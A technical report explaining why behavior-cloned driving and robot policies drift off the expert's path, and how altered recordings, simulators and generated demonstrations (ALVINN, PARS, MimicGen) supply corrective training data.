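# Covering the states an imitating policy will reach: synthetic data, extra hardware and expert queries compared

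## Why a policy that copies an expert drifts off course

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone or something that already does it well. It suits tasks that people can perform more easily than describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning methods, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Engineers have used imitation learning for cars, helicopters, robot arms and game-playing programs. A long-standing weakness of its simplest version is that the system learns only from situations the demonstrator got into, but gets into others once it acts for itself.

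Engineers can teach a car to keep its lane by recording a person driving for some hours, saving the image from a forward camera and the steering angle several times a second. The person is the *expert* (in other projects the expert is a program, such as a planner with a precise map). The system that will copy the person is the *learner*, and it learns a *policy*, a rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. In *behavior cloning*, engineers treat the recording as an ordinary supervised-learning dataset, with images as inputs and steering angles as outputs, and train a neural network to match the person's angles. Then they let the network drive. One such run, in which the policy's own actions determine what it sees next, is a *rollout*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, $T$.

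Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded image shows the road from there. Suppose a network trained on these images steers slightly too far left. The next image shows the road from 20 centimetres off center, which is a little unlike anything in the recording, so its next steering angle is a little less reliable. A few steps later the car is half a metre off and heading for the verge, and the network has no example of what to do because the expert never needed to get back. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) notes that the model learns the expert's responses to situations the expert caused, but then has to respond to situations caused by its own driving. Dean Pomerleau had observed the effect in 1989, in early work on steering a vehicle with a neural network.

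### Two distributions of states

A *state* is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: the car's position, heading and speed, and the road ahead. (The camera image is an observation of the state. Most of the theory ignores the difference, which will matter later.) Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write the probability of a whole rollout $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ as a product:

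$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(u_t\mid x_t)\,p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,u_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the action, $p_0$ the distribution of starting states, and $p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,u_t)$ the physics of the car and the road. When the learner replaces the expert, the physics stays the same but the factor $\pi(u_t\mid x_t)$ changes. This factor occurs once per step, so a small change in the policy can lead to quite different states by the end.

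The standard notation for this comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when $\pi$ has acted from the start, and $d_\pi=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t d_\pi^t$ for its average over the rollout. In other words, if someone stopped the car at a random step, $d_\pi$ would give the chances of finding it in each state. Let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy and $\ell(s,\pi)$ the error of $\pi$ in state $s$, for instance 1 if it picks a different action from the expert and 0 if it picks the same one. Behavior cloning looks for the policy that minimizes

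$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

whereas the car's performance in use depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

The only difference between training and use is the source of the states, which come from the expert in training and from the policy itself in use. This is called *covariate shift*, a change in the distribution of states while the right action in each state stays the same. It isn't specific to vehicles. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses the same pair of distributions to set up the training of language-model agents.

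Minimizing the second expression directly is hard, and behavior cloning does not attempt it. Engineers don't know $d_\pi$ in advance and can only sample it by running the policy, and every change to the policy changes the states on which they should evaluate it.

The usual check on a trained network can miss the problem. If the engineers hold back a tenth of the recording as a test set, those images also come from $d_{\pi^*}$, so the network may score very well on them. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) warns that models that score well on recorded data do not necessarily drive well, and *Physical AI* recommends full-task rollouts alongside the test score.

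### What one error in a hundred costs

Suppose the network picks a wrong action in 1% of the states on the expert's path, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and a rollout lasts $T = 100$ steps. The error rate alone does not determine how many of those steps will be wrong.

If the car is back among familiar states by the next step, whatever it did wrong, then every step carries the same 1% chance and the expected number of wrong steps is $T\varepsilon = 1$. Now suppose instead that the first error takes the car into states where every later action is wrong as well. Step $t$ is then right only if all of the first $t$ steps were right, which has probability $0.99^t$, and the expected number of wrong steps is

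$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right)\approx 37.$$

So two cars with identical test scores can differ by a factor of 37 on the road. Ross and colleagues cite an intermediate case, a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which an error flips every later answer until a second error flips them back. At the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, its formula gives about 29 wrong steps.

### The worst case

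Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a general bound. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a $T$-step rollout, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average chance that the learner disagrees with the expert in the states that the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

Summing the chances of error at each step shows that the probability that the learner has left the expert's path by any given step is at most $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case, each step after it leaves has a cost of 1. Over $T$ steps, the expected cost from leaving the path is therefore at most $T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$.

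| Error rate $\varepsilon$ | Steps $T$ | Wrong steps if every error is repaired at once | Wrong steps if no error is ever repaired | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |

In the first row the bound is useless, since a 100-step rollout cannot contain more than 100 wrong steps. In the other two rows, doubling the length of the drive doubles the number of wrong steps if the car recovers and nearly quadruples it if the car does not, which is where the square in the bound comes from. The bound is about twice the fourth column in those rows because the column spreads the errors evenly over the drive. If the average error rate is the same but all the error falls on the first step (a 10% chance of a fatal first move, for $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$), the expected number of wrong steps is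 exactly 10, so the bound is tight. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that a problem with three states is enough to show this.

The bound is so pessimistic because it relies on few assumptions. Costs must lie between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ must be the true error rate over the expert's states, not the error on the training images. The bound makes no assumption about how easily the car can recover from a mistake or how the learner behaves off the expert's path.

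### Recoverability

This report uses *recoverability* to mean how well the expert can correct for a single bad action. Consider two drives that start in the same state, one that the learner visits. In the first, the car takes any one action and the expert drives the rest of the way. In the second, the expert drives from the start. The largest amount by which the first drive's cost can exceed the second's, over all such states and actions, is $u$, so a small $u$ means good recoverability. On a wide, empty road, $u$ is small because the expert steers back within a few steps. On a cliff road, a single bad action can add cost at every remaining step, and $u$ can be as large as $T$.

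Ross and colleagues show that if a policy errs at rate $\varepsilon$ on the states that it visits *itself*, then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon.$$

The proof starts with a drive controlled entirely by the expert and replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each of the $T$ replacements adds at most $u$ to the total cost, and only when the learner and expert disagree. With $u = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the total cost of a 100-step drive is at most 3 higher than the expert's. If $u$ is close to $T$, the guarantee is no better than before.

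The $\varepsilon$ in $T^2\varepsilon$ and the $\varepsilon$ in $uT\varepsilon$ are different quantities, so a forgiving environment does not rescue behavior cloning. Engineers can estimate the first from held-out demonstrations. Estimating the second requires knowing the right action wherever the learner goes. A small $u$ means that the *expert* could get back from half a metre off center, but a network that has never seen the road from there may still be wrong at every step. Adding data for such states is one way to lower the second error rate.

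### Why more demonstrations may not help

Recording more driving sometimes fixes the drift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts the cases by whether the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy and whether the expert ever visits the states that the learner will reach.

If the policy class contains the expert's policy, enough data drives the error to zero and there is no drift to correct. Many research benchmarks are like this. With 25 expert runs, behavior cloning scored 5349 against the expert's 5496 on a simulated two-legged walker, and 4605 against 4487 on a simulated runner called HalfCheetah. It did worse on Ant, a four-legged robot, scoring 3353 against 4186 with a very wide spread. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors that engineers meet in real systems.

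Now suppose the learner cannot match the expert exactly, but no state is more than $C$ times as common under the learner as under the expert. The extra cost is then at most $TCu\varepsilon$ (or $T^2\varepsilon$, if that is smaller), where $\varepsilon$ is again the error on the expert's states. An expert driver who occasionally drifts towards the edge of the lane and recovers might provide this coverage. With $C=5$ and $u=3$, the extra cost of the 100-step drive at $\varepsilon=0.01$ is at most 15.

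If the learner reaches a state that the expert never visits, $C$ is infinite, and another thousand hours of the same driving will not change that. Spencer and colleagues argue that, in the worst case, only repeated access to the expert removes the quadratic growth. This assumes there is no other source of labels for the missing states, which synthetic data and extra sensors are meant to provide.

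More recent theory is more favorable to behavior cloning. The older analysis bounds the error at each step, and the resulting bound on the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is the horizon. Foster and colleagues instead bound the difference between whole trajectories, for behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss (which penalizes a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action). If the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the learner uses one network for every step, the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ for a given number of demonstrations. No method that queries the expert can improve on this without further assumptions about the class of policies. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, they scaled rewards to remove the effect of episode length, and the shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

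That result is an important correction to the common belief that behavior cloning must degrade quadratically. But it mostly applies when the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, and the quadratic term can return when the expert acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues think it likely that the reported instabilities are real and that current theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

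Recording more good driving does not always improve a driving policy. Spencer and colleagues describe a network whose inputs include the car's previous action. In the recordings, a driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so the network learns to brake whenever its previous action was braking. If it brakes once by mistake while driving, that action becomes an input and it keeps braking. More hours of good driving contain the same near-perfect correlation. Unlimited data would fix this if it covered every state, which good driving does not. The recordings are also mostly of straight roads at steady speed, so the network's average error can fall while it gets worse in rare situations. Tampuu and colleagues report that training on more data can reduce a model's ability to generalize.

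Varied demonstrations work better than repetitive ones. *DiscoDemo* (2026) tests a method that searches for many different successful ways of doing a robot task, trains on all of them, and then adds corrective data for states off the successful paths. The corrections still improved the policy, so variety had not removed the covariate shift. The varied dataset also still outperformed a baseline that received the same corrections, so neither kind of data replaces the other.

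### What an added sample has to get right

Most of these states are *off-trajectory states*, which are near the demonstrated paths but not on them. The action attached to such a state is a *corrective label* if it leads back towards the demonstrated behavior. Performance in use is $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}[\ell(s,\pi)]$. This expression contains a distribution, an input and (inside $\ell$) a target, and three requirements follow from it.

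A state is worth adding to the training data only if the learner is likely to reach it. An image from half a metre off center is useful, but one from the middle of a field probably isn't, and it uses up some of the network's capacity. Retraining changes the policy and therefore $d_\pi$, the distribution of states it visits, so which states are likely also changes.

An artificial image of an off-course state must look as a real one would. If it has a blurred edge that real images lack, the network may learn to steer back when it sees the blur, which won't help on the road.

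The steering label for an off-center image must also guide the car back to the middle of the lane. An expert in the middle steers straight ahead, so copying that angle onto an image from the left edge would teach the car to stay at the left edge. Too sharp a correction would send it across to the other side.

*PredActor* (2026), a paper on humanoid robot control, points out that people sometimes confuse the question of who visits a state with the question of who supplies its label. The strategies differ on both. To make *synthetic data*, engineers choose the off-trajectory states themselves and compute both observation and label, by altering recordings or by simulation. Nobody has to visit those states, but the result depends entirely on the quality of the computation. With *additional sensors or collection devices*, such as a second camera mounted to one side, engineers record real observations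 from off-center positions while the expert drives normally, but they usually still have to compute the label. When engineers *ask the expert*, as in the algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), they let the learner act and have the expert label the states it actually reaches. This takes the expert's time and requires running a policy that is not yet good. *Noise injection* lies between synthetic data and expert queries. Engineers disturb the expert's actions during the demonstration, and the expert, pushed off the path, demonstrates the way back.

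## Synthetic data made by altering recorded demonstrations

An image of the road taken from the middle of the lane contains most of what a camera half a metre to the left would have recorded. Software can compute that second view and use simple geometry to find a steering angle for it. Dean Pomerleau did this at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990 for ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small network that steered a converted van. Machine-learning researchers call such changes to recorded data *augmentation*.

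### ALVINN's shifted images

ALVINN's first training set contained only artificial road scenes. Pomerleau used a program to draw 1,200 of them because collecting real images for every kind of road and camera position looked too difficult. The resulting network drove a 400-metre path through woods at up to 3.5 miles per hour. But drawing the scenes took six hours of computing, and a program that could draw highways or open country would have been far more complicated.

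*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) replaced the drawings with live images. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the camera's latest image and the person's current steering direction. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the network got no examples of steering back to it. Swerving on purpose would have provided them, but someone would have had to switch learning off during each swerve outwards, or the network would have learned to leave the road as well. Swerving in traffic is also dangerous.

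So Pomerleau made the off-center images in software. His program made 14 altered copies of each camera image, which was reduced to 30 by 32 pixels. In these copies, the van appears up to 1.25 metres to either side and turned by up to 6 degrees. The program computed a new steering direction for each copy. It then added the original and its copies to a store of 200 examples, replacing older examples with similar steering directions, and trained the policy once on the whole store. Training took about 50 of these rounds, or five minutes of driving.

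*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes a slightly different method. The program shifted each image seven times to each side in steps of 0.25 metres, without rotating it. To make room for the new examples, it discarded the ten on which the network already did best and five at random. The random discards removed wrong labels caused by the driver's momentary mistakes. Augmentation makes these mistakes more harmful because each one produces fifteen wrong labels.

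Networks trained this way drove on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They reached 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, and kept going for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they came to a difficult intersection. Neither paper reports a network trained on the same drives without the altered images, so the results don't show how much of this success came from the shifting.

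### Filling in what the camera did not see

The image computation assumes that the ground is flat. For each pixel of the new image, the program works out which spot on the ground it would show, then finds the original pixel that showed that spot. On flat ground this mapping is the same for every image, so the program can compute it in advance and make an altered copy as quickly as an ordinary reduced image.

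To show the view from a van one metre further right, the altered image needs a strip of ground along its right edge that the camera never recorded. In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau first filled this strip with the nearest visible ground, which smeared the painted lane markings sideways. Both the length of the smear and the correct steering direction depended on the size of the shift, so the network learned to steer by the smear and drove poorly on real roads, where there was none.

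He then filled each missing spot by following a line parallel to the van's heading until it reached visible ground. Lane markings and road edges mostly run in that direction too, so the extended lines looked natural. The network had 30 output units, ranging from sharp left to sharp right. On 100 real images, its average steering error fell 37%, from 3.5 to 2.2 units. The test compared the network with a person's ordinary steering, so it measured accuracy in the expert's states, not the ability to return to them.

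### Which changes need a new label

Engineers also augment images by changing their brightness, blurring them or adding artificial fog. A darker image of the same road requires the same steering angle, so the recorded label is still correct. These changes make a policy less sensitive to weather and camera quality, but they do not supply off-trajectory states, because the car is still in the middle of the lane.

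Shifting or rotating the view simulates a car in a different position or heading, so the correct action changes too. A practical test of whether an alteration needs a new action label is whether the expert would have acted differently had the change been real. The answer can depend on which action the policy controls. In dense fog, for example, a careful driver would keep the same steering angle but slow down.

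### How the return time gets into the label

Pomerleau calculated the new steering direction with a rule called *pure pursuit*. The rule is to pick a target point on the desired path some distance ahead and steer along the circular arc that leads there from the car's current position and heading.

Consider a car on a straight road that points along the lane but is a distance $e$ to the left of its center. The target is on the center line, at a straight-line distance $L$ from the car. The center of the circle is directly to the car's right, at the turning radius $r$, and must be equally far from the car and from the target. This gives

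$$(r-e)^2+(L^2-e^2)=r^2,$$

which simplifies to $L^2=2re$. The curvature of the arc is therefore

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{r}=\frac{2e}{L^2}.$$

At 15 metres per second, a car that is 0.5 metres off center and aims to return over 2 seconds has $L=30$ metres and $r=900$ metres. If it aims to return over 1 second, $L$ is 15 metres and $r$ is 225 metres. Halving the time makes the curve four times as sharp and raises the sideways acceleration from 0.25 to 1 metre per second squared. Both labels are correct in that they lead back to the center, and there is no basis in the recording for preferring either.

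On a bend, the correction adds to the driver's own steering. For example, a driver might be on a curve with a radius of 300 metres, with the same 30-metre look-ahead. If the altered image places the car 0.5 metres towards the outside of the bend, Pomerleau's full formula gives a radius of about 226 metres. If it places the car 0.5 metres towards the inside, the radius is about 449 metres. In terms of curvature, each label is the driver's own value plus or minus roughly 1/900 per metre.

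The return time is also only nominal. A policy that copied these labels perfectly would pick a new target at every step, and its corrections would become gentler as it approached the center. For small angles on a straight road, the offset after a distance $x$ is

$$e\,\exp(-x/L)\left[\cos(x/L)+\sin(x/L)\right].$$

After the 2 seconds in the example, the car is still about 25 centimetres off center. It takes about 4 seconds to come within 4 centimetres of it, and then it overshoots slightly.

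Pomerleau found by trial that looking 2 to 3 seconds ahead gave accurate and stable control between 5 and 55 miles per hour. Across that range of look-ahead times, the radius for the half-metre offset varies from 900 to 2,025 metres. He compared the rule with an experiment by Reid, Solowka and Billing, in which people driving at 50 kilometres per hour responded to a one-metre displacement with radii between 511 and 1,194 metres. For a look-ahead of 2.3 seconds, his formula gives about 511 metres (he prints 594, which does not follow from it), matching the sharpest human response. The gentlest corresponds to about 3.5 seconds. The label therefore depends on the look-ahead time the designer chooses, and the network will learn a sharp or gentle correction accordingly, regardless of what the recorded driver would have done.

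### Adding noise to a state and keeping the action

For a robot arm, the state may be a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and the position of an object, which is much easier to alter than a camera image. A further shortcut is to skip the relabelling, by adding a little random noise to the recorded state and keeping the recorded action.

In *Grasping with Chopsticks*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2020) altered demonstrations recorded on a robot arm that held a pair of chopsticks. A person operating the arm remotely provided 500 successful grasps for each of three objects (a 1-centimetre cube and balls of 20 and 14 millimetres). During training, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the state in 20% of the examples and left the action unchanged. They reasoned that because the altered examples needed no new labels, it was enough to cover the area around the demonstrations, without trying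 to predict which states the robot would reach.

The policy's overall success rate rose from 44% to 72%, with 25 trials per object. Success with the cube stayed at 92%, while the large ball rose from 16% to 76% and the small ball from 24% to 48%. With 25 trials, the small ball's improvement is only just distinguishable from luck. Plots of the states the robot visited also showed that it stayed closer to the demonstrations.

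The old action could serve as a correction because of what an action was on this robot. Each action was a target pose, an instruction to bring the chopsticks to a given position and angle. Let $x_t$ be a recorded pose, $x_{t+1}$ the next one, and $\eta$ the noise. If the controller reaches its target, a robot that starts at $x_t+\eta$ ends at $x_{t+1}$, and the error is gone. (A real controller covers only part of the distance in one step, but it moves the right way.)

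Now let the action be a displacement, $x_{t+1}-x_t$. The same robot ends at

$$x_t+\eta+(x_{t+1}-x_t)=x_{t+1}+\eta,$$

so the error is exactly as large as before. Training on such examples teaches the policy to ignore its own deviation. Steering a car this way can be worse. A car at 15 metres per second that points 2 degrees away from the lane drifts sideways by another half metre every second if it keeps the recorded angle. Ke and colleagues note that their assumption also fails for robots whose actions are motor torques.

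The same property of target poses also makes a simple lookup method useful as a fallback. When the robot is far from all recorded states, this method takes over from the policy and uses the actions recorded in the nearest ones. Each recorded action is a pose the expert commanded, so it brings the robot back to the recorded states. The policy and lookup method together succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 82.7% for the human operator.

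### Supervising only the later steps

Many recent robot policies predict an *action chunk*, a sequence of actions that the robot executes without using new observations. Engineers then don't need to choose a return path, because they can specify where the robot should be by the end of the chunk and let the network determine how it gets there. Park and Lee (2026) call their version Perturbation-Augmented Recovery Supervision (PARS) in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*.

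A PARS training step starts with a recorded observation $o$ and the $H=20$ actions $\mathbf{a}$ that followed it. The observation contains the robot's own state (joint angles, joint velocities and gripper state) and a description of its surroundings. PARS adds a random amount $\eta$, drawn uniformly between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, to each number in the robot's state and leaves the description unchanged. The policy predicts 20 actions from this perturbed observation $\tilde o$, but only the last ten are compared with the recording. The first $H_r=10$ have no target, so the policy can use them to move from the perturbed state back to the recorded trajectory.

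The loss also includes ordinary behavior cloning on the unperturbed observation:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(o),\mathbf{a}\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big([f(\tilde o)]_{H_r:H},\,[\mathbf{a}]_{H_r:H}\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the policy, $\ell$ measures the difference between two sequences, the subscript $H_r:H$ selects the later steps, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the added term.

In the experiments, the network outputs changes in joint angle. Comparing those changes directly would bring back the problem of displacements, so for the later steps PARS adds them up and compares the resulting joint positions. Suppose the recording has a joint at 0.50 radians, then at 0.80 radians at the first supervised step. If the perturbation changes the first reading to 0.58, the predicted changes up to the supervised step must add up to 0.22 radians instead of 0.30. The network can spread this 0.08-radian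 correction over the free steps in any way.

Park and Lee analyse the added term for a squared-error loss. For small noise, the later part of the prediction changes by approximately $J\eta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the rates at which the later positions respond to the robot's sensed state. The noise has mean zero, so its first-order effect averages out. If the policy already fits the recording well, the average added loss is approximately

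$$\tfrac12\big\|[f(o)]_{H_r:H}-[\mathbf{a}]_{H_r:H}\big\|^2+\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\|J\|_F^2,$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. The second term penalizes the policy if its later positions depend on where the arm started. For positions that is the right penalty, since an arm that ends up in the same place from slightly different starting points has recovered.

Ordinary noise augmentation applies the same kind of penalty to all 20 steps. With position targets, that leaves the arm no time to return to the recorded path. After a perturbation of 0.1 radians, the arm would have to move an extra 2 radians per second to be back on the path at the first step, 0.05 seconds later. The planner that produced the demonstrations was limited to 1 radian per second. Spreading the same correction over ten steps adds only 0.2 radians per second.

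### What PARS achieved on 51 tasks

Park and Lee tested PARS in simulation on 51 tasks from RLBench, a collection of robot-arm exercises such as opening a drawer or hanging up a phone. They trained a separate policy for each task on 100 demonstrations from RLBench's planner and ran it for 50 episodes. The policies took numerical inputs rather than images. Each policy predicted 20 actions at a time and executed all of them before observing again.

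The experiments used six types of policy. A transformer and ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) predict the whole action sequence directly. Diffusion and flow-matching policies start from random numbers and refine them into a sequence. Streaming flow policies generate the movement from start to finish, with a built-in pull towards the demonstrated path. KDPE samples many sequences from the diffusion policy and picks a typical one. Diffusion and flow matching do not train directly on finished sequences, so for these PARS adjusts a sequence from the current policy until its later part fits the recording, then uses the result as the training target.

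| Policy | No augmentation | Ordinary noise | PARS | Tasks on which PARS equals or beats no augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 58.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% | 48 of 51 |
| Streaming flow | 49.8% | 46.7% | 61.6% | 44 of 51 |
| Transformer | 57.4% | 59.3% | 67.7% | 46 of 51 |
| ACT | 58.8% | 60.0% | 68.2% | 48 of 51 |
| Diffusion | 47.6% | 46.2% | 56.0% | 46 of 51 |
| KDPE | 53.5% | 56.7% | 60.2% | 42 of 51 |

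PARS beats no augmentation by 7 to 12 percentage points, but these gains are probably overstated. For every task, Park and Lee searched over noise settings and reported the best one, with a single random seed. At a true success rate of 50%, a score from 50 episodes has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best of four equally good settings would look about 7 points better than it is. PARS also beats ordinary noise by 3.5 to 15 points, and this comparison is fairer because the settings for ordinary noise also varied by task.

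The averages also hide some large losses. On a task of pressing several buttons, PARS lowered the transformer's success rate from 90% to 44% and ACT's from 100% to 68%. Every policy scored zero on stacking blocks, with and without PARS.

Park and Lee also tested recovery directly. They ran the unaugmented policies, kept the quarter of visited states that were furthest from any demonstration, and had each policy predict a sequence from there. Without PARS, the predicted positions mostly moved further from the demonstrations. With PARS, they ended closer for four of the six policy types, while for diffusion and KDPE they still moved away, but less. The test is more convincing than the success rates alone because these states came from the policies' real errors rather than the artificial noise, although the robot did not execute the predicted movements.

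Because the first ten steps are left free, the arm might jerk. Park and Lee derive a condition under which it stays within the planner's speed and acceleration limits, but the condition can hardly be met at the noise sizes they use. With noise of 0.03 radians on seven joints and a gripper, it would hold only if the predicted positions shifted by less than about 3% of the perturbation, but a smooth return has to start from where the arm is, which requires a larger shift. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the measured movements are better evidence. For most policy types, these movements reached very high speeds and accelerations less often than those of policies trained with ordinary noise. The diffusion policies still exceeded the acceleration limit fairly often.

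### Rotated views in recent driving systems

Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) also rotate the view in *DriveSuprim*, but for a somewhat different purpose, which is to add more turns to the data. Their driving planner scores 8,192 possible paths and picks the best. Only 8% of the recorded paths in its dataset, NAVSIM, turn by more than 30 degrees. They join the images from neighboring cameras into a wide strip and cut out a window shifted to one side, as if the car had turned by an angle $\theta$ of up to 30 degrees. They then rotate the human driver's path around the car's position by $-\theta$, so that it covers the same ground as before.

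A turn on the spot is easier to imitate than a sideways shift. When a camera only rotates, near and far objects move together in the image, so the program needs no assumption about flat ground, and the neighboring cameras supply the real pixels that ALVINN had to invent. (The cameras are not all in one place, so the fit is approximate.)

The label is less realistic, because a car that has suddenly turned by 30 degrees cannot follow a path that leads off at an angle to its nose. At 15 metres per second, the point on the path half a second ahead is 7.5 metres away and, after the turn, 3.75 metres to the side. The pure pursuit formula gives a turning radius of 7.5 metres to reach that point, which requires a sideways acceleration of about three times gravity. DriveSuprim does not have to reproduce the rotated path exactly, because it chooses from a fixed list of paths. A network that outputs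 steering angles directly would need a return path that the car could follow.

In the full system, the rotated data raised the benchmark score modestly, from 86.4 to 87.1. The benchmark scores predicted paths on safety and progress, so it gives little evidence of whether a car recovers from its own errors over a long drive. Compared with an earlier planner, the system improved most on turns (by 2.9 points on left turns, against 0.9 on nearly straight roads), but this comparison also includes the system's other changes. ALVINN rotated images and recomputed their labels in 1990, although Yao and colleagues call their study the first to try corruption-style augmentation in end-to-end driving.

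### How far an altered recording can go

All these methods work close to the recorded path. ALVINN's altered images showed the van shifted by less than two metres, and the program had to fill in more missing parts of the picture as the shift grew. The analysis of PARS holds only for small noise, and Park and Lee expect that larger deviations may need more than ten free steps.

Engineers also have to choose the size of the perturbation. The policy will leave the covered area if the perturbation is too small, but a large one can attach an action to a state where that action does harm, which is why Ke and colleagues kept theirs small. They set one noise level by hand for all dimensions of the state. Park and Lee searched separately for each task, and the ranges they chose varied from 0.01–0.03 to 0.05–0.15. PARS needs no interaction with the environment during training, but choosing its settings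 by success rate means running many trained policies. This is easy in simulation. On a physical robot, it would cancel much of the benefit of training without interaction, unless engineers found settings that carry over between tasks.

Altering a recorded demonstration changes the robot's apparent position but leaves its surroundings as they were recorded. One ALVINN network, trained on a dirt road with a ditch on the right, came to rely on the ditch and swerved from side to side when it drove the other way, with the ditch on its left. Shifting the images could not prevent this, since the ditch was on the right in every copy. PARS has a similar limitation, because it changes where the arm seems to be but does not move a cup that the arm would have knocked over on its way there. With camera images, the picture would also show the arm in its old position while the joint readings gave a new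 one. Park and Lee have not yet tested PARS on images. Generating data that includes the knocked-over cup requires a simulator or a learned model of how the world responds to the robot.

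## Synthetic data from simulators and learned models

A model of the world can be a physics simulator or a neural network trained on recordings. It predicts how an action changes the surroundings, for example by knocking over a cup, or what a camera would record from a place it has never been. It can supply new states, the matching observations, the action labels, or all three.

### New starting arrangements and recovery

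Engineers use these models for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to prepare the robot for new starting arrangements, such as a cup at the back of the table instead of the front. The other is to help it recover from off-trajectory states, such as a hand that is 3 centimetres too far left as it closes on the cup.

Suppose software generates a thousand demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place and the hand moving straight to it. The hand's path varies relative to the table but is nearly the same relative to the cup. A policy trained on this data may find the cup anywhere on the table, but it has hardly any examples of what to do when its hand is 3 centimetres off that path. A thousand recoveries around a single cup position would supply those examples but wouldn't cover other cup positions. A robot can fail a trial because the cup was in an unfamiliar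 place or because the hand drifted on the way there, and success rates alone don't distinguish the two.

### Replaying demonstrations in a simulator

MimicGen is the best-known system for generating new arrangements. Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, used it to turn about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks. The software cuts each demonstration into segments, one for each object that the robot handles in turn. It then places the objects differently in a physics simulator and moves each segment along with its object:

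$$E'_t = O'\,O^{-1}E_t$$

Here $E_t$ is the recorded target pose of the robot's hand at step $t$, and $O$ and $O'$ are the old and new poses of the object. Each pose is a matrix that combines position and rotation. The product $O^{-1}E_t$ is the hand's pose relative to the object, and this relative pose stays the same. If a mug moves 15 centimetres to the right, so does every target, and if the mug turns, the hand's whole path rotates with it.

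One segment rarely ends where the next begins, so MimicGen joins them with a straight-line movement, or *interpolation*. It then runs the complete sequence in the simulator and keeps it only if the task succeeds. The method requires a known order of subtasks and the pose of each object at the start of its segment, though the trained policy can work from images alone.

For most tasks, Mandlekar and colleagues generated 1,000 demonstrations from 10 human ones. On a needle-threading task, a policy trained on the 10 originals succeeded 19% of the time, and one trained on the generated set succeeded 98% of the time. Success was 61% when the target could move as well, and 38% when both objects were in new regions of the table. Because the second policy had 100 times as many demonstrations, the rise from 19% to 98% doesn't show that a generated demonstration is as good as a human one. In a fairer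 test, policies trained on 200 generated demonstrations and on 200 human ones performed about equally well.

The interpolated movements are a weak point, because the policy learns to copy them although no expert made them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MinInter*, reduce them by choosing the source demonstration more carefully. For each new arrangement, their software adapts every available demonstration, adds up the gaps between segments and uses the demonstration with the smallest total. It measures the gap between two hand poses, with positions $p_1,p_2$ and rotation matrices $R_1,R_2$, as

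$$\delta=\tfrac12\|p_1-p_2\|_2+\tfrac12\|R_1^{-1}R_2-I\|_F .$$

For a turn by an angle $\theta$, the second norm equals $2\sqrt2\sin(\theta/2)$. If positions are in metres, a 10-degree turn counts as much as about 25 centimetres of travel, so the choice depends heavily on whether the hand already points the right way.

Wang and colleagues tested 26 versions of 12 MimicGen tasks. Policy success rose by 4.8 percentage points on average. It rose in 16 versions, stayed level in five and fell by no more than 2 points in the other five. They took the baseline's success rates from the original MimicGen paper instead of retraining those policies, so the small differences mean little.

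The success rate of generation attempts rose more, by 12.8 percentage points on average and from 36% to 77% on a three-piece assembly task. A higher success rate saves computing time and also affects which arrangements the data covers. MimicGen discards failed attempts, so arrangements where the replay tends to fail are rare in its data. On the hardest version of needle threading, only 22% of the baseline's attempts succeeded, and the 1,000 demonstrations it kept probably come disproportionately from easy arrangements.

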